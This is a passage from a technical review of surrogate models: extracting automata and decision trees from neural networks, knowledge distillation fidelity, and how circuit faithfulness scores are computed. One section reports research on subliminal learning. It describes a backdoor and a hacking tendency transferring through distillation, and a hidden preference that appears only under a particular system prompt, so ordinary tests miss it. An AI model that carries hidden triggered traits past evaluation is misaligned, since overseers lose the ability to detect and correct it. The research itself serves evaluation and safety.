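Random strings are a poor test when nearly all of them get the same answer, as they do when the task is to recognize balanced brackets. For two networks trained on this task, with letters scattered among the brackets, Weiss and colleagues therefore measured agreement on the training strings, which included many balanced and many unbalanced ones. Both extracted automata agreed with their networks on 99.98% of these strings and handled brackets correctly up to eight levels deep. When the researchers searched for counterexamples by random sampling instead of with the abstraction, agreement fell to 87% and 94%, and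 the automata were correct only to depths of two and three.

The search also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and was 100% accurate on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search soon found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Another network had to check that the digits 1 to 5 appeared in order, with lowercase letters allowed anywhere. It too had perfect training and test accuracy, but it accepted "aca11".

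For the digits, L* proposed the correct automaton for the language after 9.5 seconds. It took another 85 seconds to find "aca11", and when extraction stopped at 400 seconds, the automaton had 118 states. This larger automaton matched the network, including its mistakes, on every training string and on more than 99.9% of random ones. A fidelity test would therefore favour it over the smaller, correct one.

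The email network's mistakes were too irregular for L*, which cannot handle noise and adds states to account for each mistake. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a 134-state automaton that was hardly better than chance on the training strings.

### Automata from transformers

A transformer has no hidden state that it carries from one symbol to the next. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) used the vector just before the logits instead, and otherwise followed Weiss and colleagues. They trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. When a transformer had learned its language, extraction produced the correct machine, usually in about 0.2 seconds.

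Their results for parity show that the search can wrongly judge a machine equivalent to a transformer. The transformers did not learn parity beyond the training length, but in two of three runs the search accepted the correct parity machine within a quarter of a second. It had stopped before it reached strings long enough to show the difference. Over the last ten positions of the long strings, the machines and transformers agreed 49.6% of the time on average across the three runs, no better than guessing.

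High agreement can be just as misleading about correctness. Adriaensen and Maene also trained transformers to recognise strings containing only 1s, but showed them only valid strings. Over the last ten positions of the test strings, these transformers were right 0% of the time, and the extracted machines agreed with them 100% of the time. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) extracts the automaton less directly, using a continuous-state model that imitates the transformer. Adriaensen and Maene object that the resulting automaton follows that model's states instead of the transformer's.

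Language models output probabilities, so Agarwal and colleagues work with weighted automata, which assign a number to each string. They fill in a table like the one in L*, with the model's numerical outputs as entries. If every row is a combination of the same $r$ rows, a weighted automaton with $r$ states can reproduce the outputs exactly up to a chosen length. If this holds only approximately, they can bound the error. Their proof covers a single attention layer, and they have not tried the method on a real transformer, because the table grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of two tokens, the table would have 2.5 billion rows.

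Other researchers have extracted automata from working language models to study or monitor them rather than replace them. In *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) learn probabilistic automata from language models with restricted outputs and analyse the models' statistical properties. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small state machines from logs of AI agents and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early.

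### Copying a controller

Controllers are harder to copy than classifiers, because each decision affects the inputs that come next. Suppose someone records a network balancing a pole on a moving cart, and trains a decision tree to choose the same actions. The network keeps the pole nearly upright, so the recordings contain only situations like that. If the tree makes a mistake, the pole may lean further than it ever did in the recordings, and the tree has no examples of how to recover.

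Errors then compound. A tree that makes a mistake on 0.1% of the network's states and never recovers would complete about 82% of 200-step runs without a mistake. But on average it would spend about 19 of the 200 steps off course, rather than the 0.2 expected from its error rate alone. While errors are rare, the average number of steps off course grows roughly with the square of the run's length.

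*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, a method for training a decision tree to imitate a network. It builds on an earlier algorithm, DAgger, which lets the tree choose the actions, records the states it reaches, and labels each one with the action the network would have chosen there. The algorithm then trains a new tree on all the data so far and repeats the process. After a few rounds, the data includes the situations that the tree's own mistakes lead to, along with the actions the network would take to recover from them.

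VIPER also concentrates on the states where a mistake would be expensive. It weights each state $s$ by

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the total future reward if the network stays in control, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if the controller first takes action $a$ and the network then takes over. If one wrong move would end the game, the state gets a large weight. If all actions lead to much the same result, it gets almost none.

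Bastani and colleagues use a corridor example to show that agreement rate can rank a useless controller far above a good one. The network walks left and then takes a side exit to a large prize. A controller that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at the exit, and gets nothing. One that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, but reaches a slightly smaller prize at the other end.

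They also prove that with this weighting the shortfall in reward grows at most in proportion to the length of the run, as long as the weighted training error stays small. The bound for DAgger can grow with the square of the length. But the proof requires a kind of loss function that decision trees don't have, so it doesn't cover the trees VIPER produces. In practice, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score on the video game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes.

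### What was proved about the trees

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't follow the decisions of such deep trees. A computer can still verify them, because every route through a tree is a list of simple comparisons. Bastani and colleagues gave a tree and the equations of a simplified Pong to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist. The tree had 31 nodes and, like the network it was extracted from, had played perfectly in tests. But the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. After the researchers added a node to correct this, the solver proved that the tree never loses. For the pole on the cart, the solver proved that a three-node tree keeps the pole up,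 but only for the first ten steps and with simplified physics.

Like the Dafny proof for the binary adder, these proofs show that a tree meets a specification, not that it agrees with the network. The original network did not fail from the starting position where the tree failed, so the extraction had introduced that fault. Bastani and colleagues add that they cannot know whether the network has other faults.

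A proof that the extracted model agrees with the network would have to cover the network too, and networks are much harder for solvers to analyze. Bastani and colleagues measured how far a state could change before a Pong controller chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state for the decision tree. For a network, the solver took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

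### Rules from language-model classifiers

Specifications for judgments about text are much harder to write, and the evidence for rules extracted from language models consists of agreement rates. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from models that judge whether text is harmful. A rule might call a request harmful because it asks for a weapon, even though the request is set in a video game. The rules agreed with the models 57% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. The 98% was on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where always answering "harmful" would also agree with any competent judge most of the time.

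In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on each of six yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting spam or sarcasm. Besides querying the model, their method translates its internal vectors into words. "Amazing" and "worse" can both be active for a text that contains neither. The method selects 16 such words for each task and fits a scorecard, in which each active word adds or subtracts points and the total determines the decision.

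The scorecards agreed with the classifiers on 88.8% of test inputs on average, from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam. On the 281 inputs that the classifiers got wrong, agreement was only 66.2%. When Gao and colleagues refitted the points to the correct labels instead of the classifiers' decisions, agreement fell only slightly, to 88.7% overall and 63.7% on the inputs the classifiers got wrong. The scorecards therefore seem to capture mainly what the classifiers share with the correct labels, and much less of what is peculiar to the classifiers.

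These scorecards can't replace a classifier, because they need its internal vectors. To make a standalone version, Gao and colleagues trained a separate text model with 33 million parameters to predict which of the 16 words would be active and to match the classifier's decisions. Average agreement with the classifier rose to 93.3%, but the text model got all 16 words right on only 17.1% of inputs, so it didn't closely reproduce the internal evidence behind those decisions.

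The same text model matched the classifiers' decisions 92.8% of the time when it imitated them directly, without a scorecard, and the difference from the scorecard version was not significant on any task. The scorecard apparently does not reduce fidelity, but it is only the surrogate's last step, and the surrogate still needs a neural network to process the text.

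## Does a model trained to imitate a network make the same decisions?

A surrogate can also be another neural network. Developers often train a small network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher), then deploy the student, which takes less compute to run. This technique is called knowledge distillation. It doesn't produce readable code, but it works on language and images, which program extraction mostly can't handle. Students are often accurate, but in most experiments they match their teachers' decisions much less closely than their accuracy suggests.

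### The distillation loss

A classifier normally trains on inputs paired with correct labels. In distillation, it trains on the probabilities that the teacher gives to every class. For a photo of a leopard, a teacher might give 98.2% to "leopard", 1.8% to "tiger" and 0.03% to "bus". The label contains only the right answer, but the probabilities also show that leopards look more like tigers than like buses.

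The usual loss goes back to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. Let $z_t$ and $z_s$ be the logits of the teacher and the student, $y$ the correct label and $\sigma$ the softmax function. Training minimises

$$\alpha\,H(y,\sigma(z_s)) + (1-\alpha)\,\tau^2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\sigma(z_t/\tau)\,\|\,\sigma(z_s/\tau)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary training error against the correct label. The second is the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them, and at $\alpha = 0$ the student is trained without the correct labels.

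The temperature $\tau$ softens the probabilities. The leopard probabilities above come from logits of 8, 4 and 0. At a temperature of 4, these become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%, so the unlikely classes have much more influence on training. At very high temperatures, the student in effect matches the teacher's logits directly, with every class counting equally. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the gradients getting smaller as the temperature rises.

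### Beating the teacher by failing to copy it

If training brought the second term to zero on every possible input, the student would be a perfect copy. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, tested how close real training comes to this. In their main experiments they set $\alpha$ to 0, and they often gave the student the same architecture as its teacher. When the architectures matched, a perfect copy was possible because the student could learn the same weights as the teacher.

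Imitation worked for LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The teacher network had trained on only 200 digits and was about 85% accurate. Stanton and colleagues used it to label up to about 750,000 images, then trained a student network on those labels. The student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images, so it must have copied more than nine in ten of the teacher's mistakes.

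Imitation didn't work for ResNet-56, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos of 100 kinds of object. The student agreed with its teacher on fewer than 80% of test images, even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images to the training set. Without many extra images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it hadn't copied the teacher exactly. As the researchers added images, agreement rose and the student's accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

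Accuracy and fidelity go together more often when the teacher is much better than the student could become by learning from labels alone. When Stanton and colleagues used teachers that averaged the predictions of several networks, students that copied these teachers more closely tended to be more accurate, though the most faithful student was not always the most accurate. Students also fail to match their teachers fully on tasks other than classifying small photos. With a single teacher of the same architecture, agreement was 85.5% on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and 86.5% on deciding whether film reviews were positive or negative.

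### Too little data, or failed training?

One possible reason for the poor match is that the training images don't fully determine the teacher's function. Like the bracket counter, a student could match the teacher on all of them and still differ elsewhere. Stanton and colleagues tested this by training the student on more varied images, made by rotating, recolouring or blending existing ones or by generating new ones. With a teacher made of five networks, the best method reached 86% agreement, but crops and flips alone reached 84.5% at the same temperature. Adding random noise or unrelated photos of house numbers made the match worse.

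A student may fail to match its teacher because it is distilled on the wrong images. A teacher has nearly memorised its own training set, so its outputs there may reveal little about what it does on new images. To test this, Stanton and colleagues split the training set in half, trained teachers on one half, and distilled students on either half. Students distilled on the half their teacher wasn't trained on agreed with it more but were less accurate, and the highest agreement in the experiment was only about 85%.

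The other possible reason is that training fails to find a student that copies the teacher, in which case the two should disagree even on the training images. When those images were only cropped and flipped, ResNet-56 students matched their teachers on almost all of them. This agreement fell to 95% when the synthetic images were added, and to 60% with a combination of rotations, flips and colour changes. Yet that combination gave better agreement on test images than some milder changes did. More varied images specify the teacher's function more precisely, but also make it harder for the student to fit.

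The clearest evidence that training causes the mismatch comes from a smaller network, ResNet-20. After 300 passes through the data, a typical length, the student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 79% of the training images. After 5,000 passes, it agreed on 83%. Stanton and colleagues then started students at points on a straight line from random weights to the teacher's final weights. Students that started a quarter of the way along or less matched the teacher poorly, while those that started three-eighths of the way along reached nearly 100% agreement. Training can therefore find a near-perfect copy from a nearby start, but not from an ordinary random one. Starting from the weights the teacher had before its own training didn't help.

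Stanton and colleagues conclude that failed optimisation is the root cause. Their explanation is convincing for ResNet-20, but the ResNet-56 students show that data matters too, because they matched the teacher on almost all training images but on under 80% of test images. Neither problem has an easy fix for someone who wants a replacement. A student can only start near the teacher's weights if it has the teacher's architecture, and then it is no smaller and needs no less compute to run.

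### Agreement needs a control

Two networks that are good at the same task will often agree even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independent models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The second model's higher agreement with the third therefore doesn't show that it is a better copy.

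To correct for this, they train a second student in exactly the same way, but from an unrelated teacher, and measure how often it agrees with the first teacher. Only the difference between the two students' rates of agreement with the first teacher is evidence of copying. In their experiments with varied images, the second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the first student did.

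Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, used simpler controls, including a network trained on the labels with no teacher. On ImageNet, a student agreed with its larger teacher on 76.5% of test images, and the control agreed on 73.6%. Imitation therefore added about three points, some of which may come from the student's higher accuracy. On a smaller version of ImageNet, the difference was only 0.2 points. That teacher was 99.98% accurate on its training images and gave its answers probabilities close to 1, so its outputs there hardly differed from the labels. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained the teacher on heavily altered images, which it could not memorise, the student agreed with it on 86.4% of test images and the control on 80.4%.

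Tests of whether one AI agent has learned to imitate another need the same kind of control. In one experiment in *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), a student model trained on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carrying out customer-service tasks. On one measure of response similarity, the student moved 1.36 points closer to Claude, but also 0.81 points closer to DeepSeek R1, whose outputs it had never seen. On another measure, the two gains were almost equal, at 0.23 and 0.20.

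A high agreement rate is hard to interpret without a control. In *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, Yaşar (2026) found that students agreed with their teachers on 95.3% to 95.5% of images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class counterpart to CIFAR-100. The teachers and students were all about 95% accurate, so they had to agree on at least about 90% of images. Yaşar doesn't report how often students trained without a teacher agreed with the same teachers, so the effect of distillation on agreement is unknown.

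Agreement on the teacher's mistakes is more revealing, because independent networks are less likely to share them. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small language models on Shakespeare and found that distillation raised agreement by up to 10 points where the teacher was wrong, but by only about 2 points where it was right. They interpret this as a bias towards copying errors. Some of the gap is expected, because models trained without a teacher already give most of the right answers, which leaves less room for improvement. The copied errors can still be specific. In one test, the teacher was trained on text with every "the" changed to "tha". Given "th" to complete, it predicted "a" 454 times and "e" 285 times. Its most closely distilled students predicted "a" 436 times on average and "e" 344 times, while models trained without a teacher predicted "a" 106 times and "e" 665 times.

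Distillation can be worthwhile even when the student copies some of the teacher's errors, if it makes the student more accurate overall. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tests distillation on networks that classify the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs tested, and removed many more mistakes than it added. But in some groups of collisions, students trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, and distillation moved students towards the teacher's mistakes.

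### Where later studies disagree

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, argue that fidelity matters more for accuracy than Stanton and colleagues thought. They trained students on different fractions of the teacher's training data. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, accuracy was 35% for students trained on labels and 61% for distilled students. With the full dataset, it was 74% and 77%. Across datasets and fractions, the more distillation raised a student's agreement with its teacher, the more it raised the student's accuracy.

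Part of this correlation arises because low accuracy limits agreement. A student that is 35% accurate can agree with a 74% accurate teacher on at most 61% of images, so almost anything that makes the student much more accurate will also make it agree with the teacher more often. The two results are compatible if a student with little data gains from its teacher mainly by learning right answers, while a student with plenty of data can sometimes do better by disagreeing with its teacher.

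In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled student language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from larger teacher models and tested them on mathematics, common sense and following instructions. How much students benefited from distillation was mostly unrelated to how often they agreed with their teachers, and on two of the six mathematics tests the relationship was negative. The similarity between the students' written reasoning and their teachers' was not significantly related to the students' performance on any test.

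Studies also disagree about whether a bigger student makes a better copy:

| Study | Students | Agreement as the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| Stanton and colleagues | Image classifiers, with depth doubled | Rises by 2 to 3 points at most |
| Mason-Williams and colleagues | Shakespeare models, from 10% to 100% of the teacher's width | Rises, mainly on the teacher's mistakes |
| Yaşar | Image classifiers with 11 and 21 million parameters | Stays the same |
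| Ramesh and colleagues | Language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Falls |

The result with language models probably differed partly because those students had already learned a great deal before distillation began, while the Shakespeare students had learned nothing. A 7-billion-parameter student could already solve most of the problems in its own way, and distillation improved its mathematics score by only 0.2 points.

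Results on temperature also conflict. Stanton and colleagues got better agreement at a temperature of 4 than at 1. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that raising it from 1 to 2 on ImageNet cut agreement from 76.5% to 73.6%, no better than a control trained without a teacher. Stanton and colleagues suggest that the best temperature depends on how confident the teacher's predictions are on its training images, which could explain the difference. When the teacher gives nearly all the probability to one class, the student can learn little from the other probabilities until a higher temperature raises them. If the probability is already spread across classes, raising the temperature may only blur the differences between them.

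### What a good score can hide

A student can match its teacher on nearly every ordinary input and still lose behaviour that matters. If one in 500 test requests is dangerous and the teacher refuses it, a student that never refuses would lose only 0.2 percentage points of agreement. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student's benchmark score should not count as sufficient evidence that distillation succeeded, and that developers should report which properties the student has lost. Researchers have examined some of these properties separately, including refusals, privacy and whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) adds that distillation can change a model's social biases in ways that standard performance scores miss.

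Distillation can also pass on behaviour that nobody intended to copy. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a language model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then train a second model on the rest. This training makes the second model more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

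Cloud and colleagues explain this by the fact that the teacher and student start from the same weights. In simplified form, the argument is short. Suppose the student has weights $\theta$ and the teacher has weights $\theta + d$, where $d$ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ describes how much each output changes with each weight. One training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J d$, and

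$$d^\top(\eta J^\top J d) = \eta\,\|Jd\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. The argument doesn't guarantee that the student will pick up the trait, and it doesn't apply if the student starts from unrelated weights.

Later experiments show that transfer can also happen between unrelated models, though it is usually much weaker. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models had started from different weights and seen their training data in a different order, 19% of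 students did, and their median increase was 0.8 points.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) attributes the transfer of traits between different models to similarities in how they convert internal vectors into tokens, which arise from training on similar text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains that transfer is weaker between different models because the internal direction that produces a trait is partly specific to each model. The teacher's data therefore pushes a different model less reliably towards the trait.

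Transfer between models was more consistent when Tang and colleagues used the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers. The student wrote continuations of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token, much as in DAgger, where a network labels the situations its imitator reaches. In 26 of 30 pairs of different models, the student picked up the teacher's preference for bears, even though the researchers had filtered references to bears out of the text. Also removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it when the teacher and student were the same model.

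Most of these experiments involve small models and harmless preferences, but more serious behaviour can transfer too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that both a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) and a tendency to hack in a simulated agent task transferred, though the effect depended heavily on the set-up. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), students became misaligned even after a filter had removed the misaligned outputs from their training data, though less often than their teachers.

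Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues still saw it when they trained all the weights, but their model was much smaller.

A student that picks up its teacher's hidden trait is a more faithful copy, but the danger is that its training data and an ordinary agreement test may not reveal the trait. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, under a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals under the same prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen. Tests under only the last two conditions would have shown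 little or no sign of the preference.

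## What do circuit faithfulness scores measure?

A circuit may match the source network more closely than a distilled student does, because it keeps the network's own weights. Many published circuits score well, but researchers get these scores by running the circuit inside the rest of the network, and the scores depend heavily on what they do with the parts outside the circuit.

### Scoring a circuit

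The most studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Kevin Wang and colleagues published it in 2023. The circuit performs a task called indirect object identification, which involves completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". It has 26 attention heads. Some of them detect that "John" occurs twice, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

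To score a circuit, researchers run the network on a prompt, ablate everything outside the circuit, and compare the output with the intact network's. For this circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated activation with its average over similar sentences that each had three different names, so that no name was repeated.

Let $d_M(x)$ be the network's logit difference on prompt $x$, meaning the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Let $d_C(x)$ be the same difference when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The usual score is the logit difference recovered:

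$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[d_C(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[d_M(x)]} \times 100\%.$$

Other researchers use the average KL divergence or the agreement rate, with the circuit in the surrogate's place.

These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 4, and the circuit's are 9 and −1. Both pairs average 4, so the circuit recovers 100% of the logit difference, although it chooses the wrong name on the second prompt. The agreement rate is only 50%. The KL divergence would also be much higher on the second prompt, at about 1.2 compared with 0.07 on the first, if the two names were the only possible outputs.

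The real circuit has the same weakness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that it matched GPT-2 well on average but not on many individual prompts. On a few prompts, it recovered tens of thousands of percent of GPT-2's logit difference. This can happen when GPT-2 barely prefers one name over the other. If GPT-2's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit recovers 20,000%.

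### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and varied the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate single connections instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Insert activations from one other prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of distinguishing between positions | Lower |
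| Average the replacement activations over more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The last change only switches the order of averaging and dividing. If the network's differences are 1 and 7 and the circuit's are 3 and 7, dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 125%, while averaging the two individual percentages gives 200%.

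Whether a test ablates components or connections matters more. Ablating a component changes the input to every later component that reads from it, whereas ablating a connection changes the input to only one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating components. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections and followed the token positions in the circuit's description, which they consider the best test of the original hypothesis as stated, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit's output favors the right name by more than the whole network's does, so the parts left out must normally reduce that margin.

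The replacement values also determine what the circuit has to do. Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes. Averages and activations from other prompts remove only what differs between prompts and keep what the prompts share, such as the information that the next word should be a name.

Miller and colleagues showed that the correct circuit can depend on the kind of ablation, even when the algorithm is known. They used a tiny transformer that a tool called Tracr had compiled from a RASP program. At each position, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position. Replacing that connection's value with its value from another string changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the value to zero destroys the information about position, so the connection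 is essential under this ablation.

Activations from other prompts can also introduce wrong answers. In a task about which of three sports an athlete plays, random guessing gives 33% accuracy, and so does replacing all the network's activations with averages. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete who plays a different sport gives 0%, because those activations carry information about the wrong sport. The published circuit for this task also scored 0% with such replacements, though its discoverers only wanted to locate where the network recalls the athlete's sport.

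### Comparing circuits with chance

An 87% score is hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would get. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore developed statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two of these came from compiled transformers, and researchers had found the other four in trained ones. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

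- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the network should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs. If $s$ is the score on the task, then $\big|\Pr_x[s_C(x) > s_M(x)] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|$ should be below 0.1.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the network's.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one that the researchers had added at random.

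| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next argument of a function) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

None of the circuits from trained networks passed the equivalence test, the test that matters most for replacement. Even a pass would be weak evidence of a match, because the result depends only on which of the two scores higher, not by how much. The circuit with logit differences of 9 and −1 scores higher than the network on exactly half of its prompts, so it would get a perfect result. A circuit can also pass because the sample was too small to reveal a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

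The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit and 50% from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

Researchers often also remove a circuit and measure how much worse the network performs, but this can be misleading. Removing either of these same two circuits did more damage than ablating the entire network when the replacement activations came from altered prompts. This did not happen with zero ablation.

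All these tests rely on typical inputs. Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed that the indirect-object circuit can fail systematically on some harmless inputs.

### The network's mistakes

If a circuit really captures how a network makes its decisions, it should reproduce the wrong ones too. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this by splitting the agreement rate in two. With $y$ as the correct answer, and $\hat{y}_C$ and $\hat{y}_M$ as the answers that the circuit and the network choose,

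$$A_{\text{ok}} = \Pr[\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M = y], \qquad A_{\text{err}} = \Pr[\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M \neq y].$$

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The researchers compared Wang and colleagues' circuit with circuits from three automated methods, all of which had tried to match the network's full output probabilities:

| Circuit | Correct answers matched (averages) | Mistakes matched (averages) | Correct answers matched (another prompt) | Mistakes matched (another prompt) |
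|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

When average activations replace the rest of the network, Wang and colleagues' circuit agrees with the full network on about 98.8% of all prompts. This high overall figure hides that the circuit fails to reproduce most of the network's mistakes. There are only two names to choose from, so whenever the circuit fails to copy a mistake, it gives the right answer. Like many distilled students, it is therefore slightly more accurate than its source, at about 99.4% compared with 99.1%.

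Circuits may match fewer of a model's mistakes than its correct answers because mistakes are too rare to influence the search for a circuit. When Zhang and colleagues gave mistakes half the weight in an ACDC search, the share of mistakes matched rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because a gap also appeared where mistakes were common. Gemma-2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, gave wrong answers to 38% of the science questions used to find one circuit. That circuit, with 1% of the model's connections, matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its mistakes.

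Networks also tend to make mistakes when two options have similar logits, and then a small error in the circuit is enough to change the decision. To test this, the researchers compared mistakes with correct answers that were equally close. For one Llama-3.1 circuit, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for mistakes, so near-ties can account for the whole gap between correct answers and mistakes. On the indirect-object task, a gap remained for every circuit.

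The mistakes that the circuit failed to reproduce depended partly on attention heads that Wang and colleagues had left out. Zhang and colleagues searched for the most useful of these and added 63 combinations of head and token position. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit matched rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Random additions with the same structure typically reached only 29.3%. The larger circuit matched 137 more of the model's mistakes but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so its overall agreement with the model rose by only about 0.1 percentage points, and an ordinary fidelity test would hardly distinguish the two circuits.

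Some of these mistakes depended on the object in the sentence, which should not affect the choice of name. The researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object, such as "bone", with what they would have read from the word "snack". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. A faithful copy has to include these heads, even though leaving them out is better for getting the right name.

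### Different inputs, different circuits

The circuit researchers find also depends on the inputs they use. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which a random sequence of words begins to repeat and the network must continue it. They used ACDC, which removes a connection if doing so changes the KL divergence from the intact network's output by less than a set threshold. They ran it three times on each of five sets of words: common words, rare words, two groups in between and a mixture. Repeating this for five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters produced 75 circuits.

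The circuits for different word frequencies had different connections, and those for rarer words were larger. These differences may not mean that the network copies rare and common words by different mechanisms, because repeated searches with words of the same frequency also found different circuits. When the researchers tested the circuits on the other groups of words, connections found for one group also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

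Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the network has several routes for the same computation, and that small differences in the data determine which routes remain after pruning. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and the tests correctly found two mechanisms. However, the researchers did not look for differences between token positions or inside individual components.

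They also found that a common way of scoring circuits can overstate accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because it keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one in the circuit. A program built only from the circuit's listed connections would get the lower score.

### Testing the steps with interchange interventions

So far, all of these scores compare outputs, which can't establish that the mechanisms match. To test whether a network follows the same steps as a proposed algorithm, researchers use interchange interventions, which replace an intermediate value computed from one input with the corresponding value from another.

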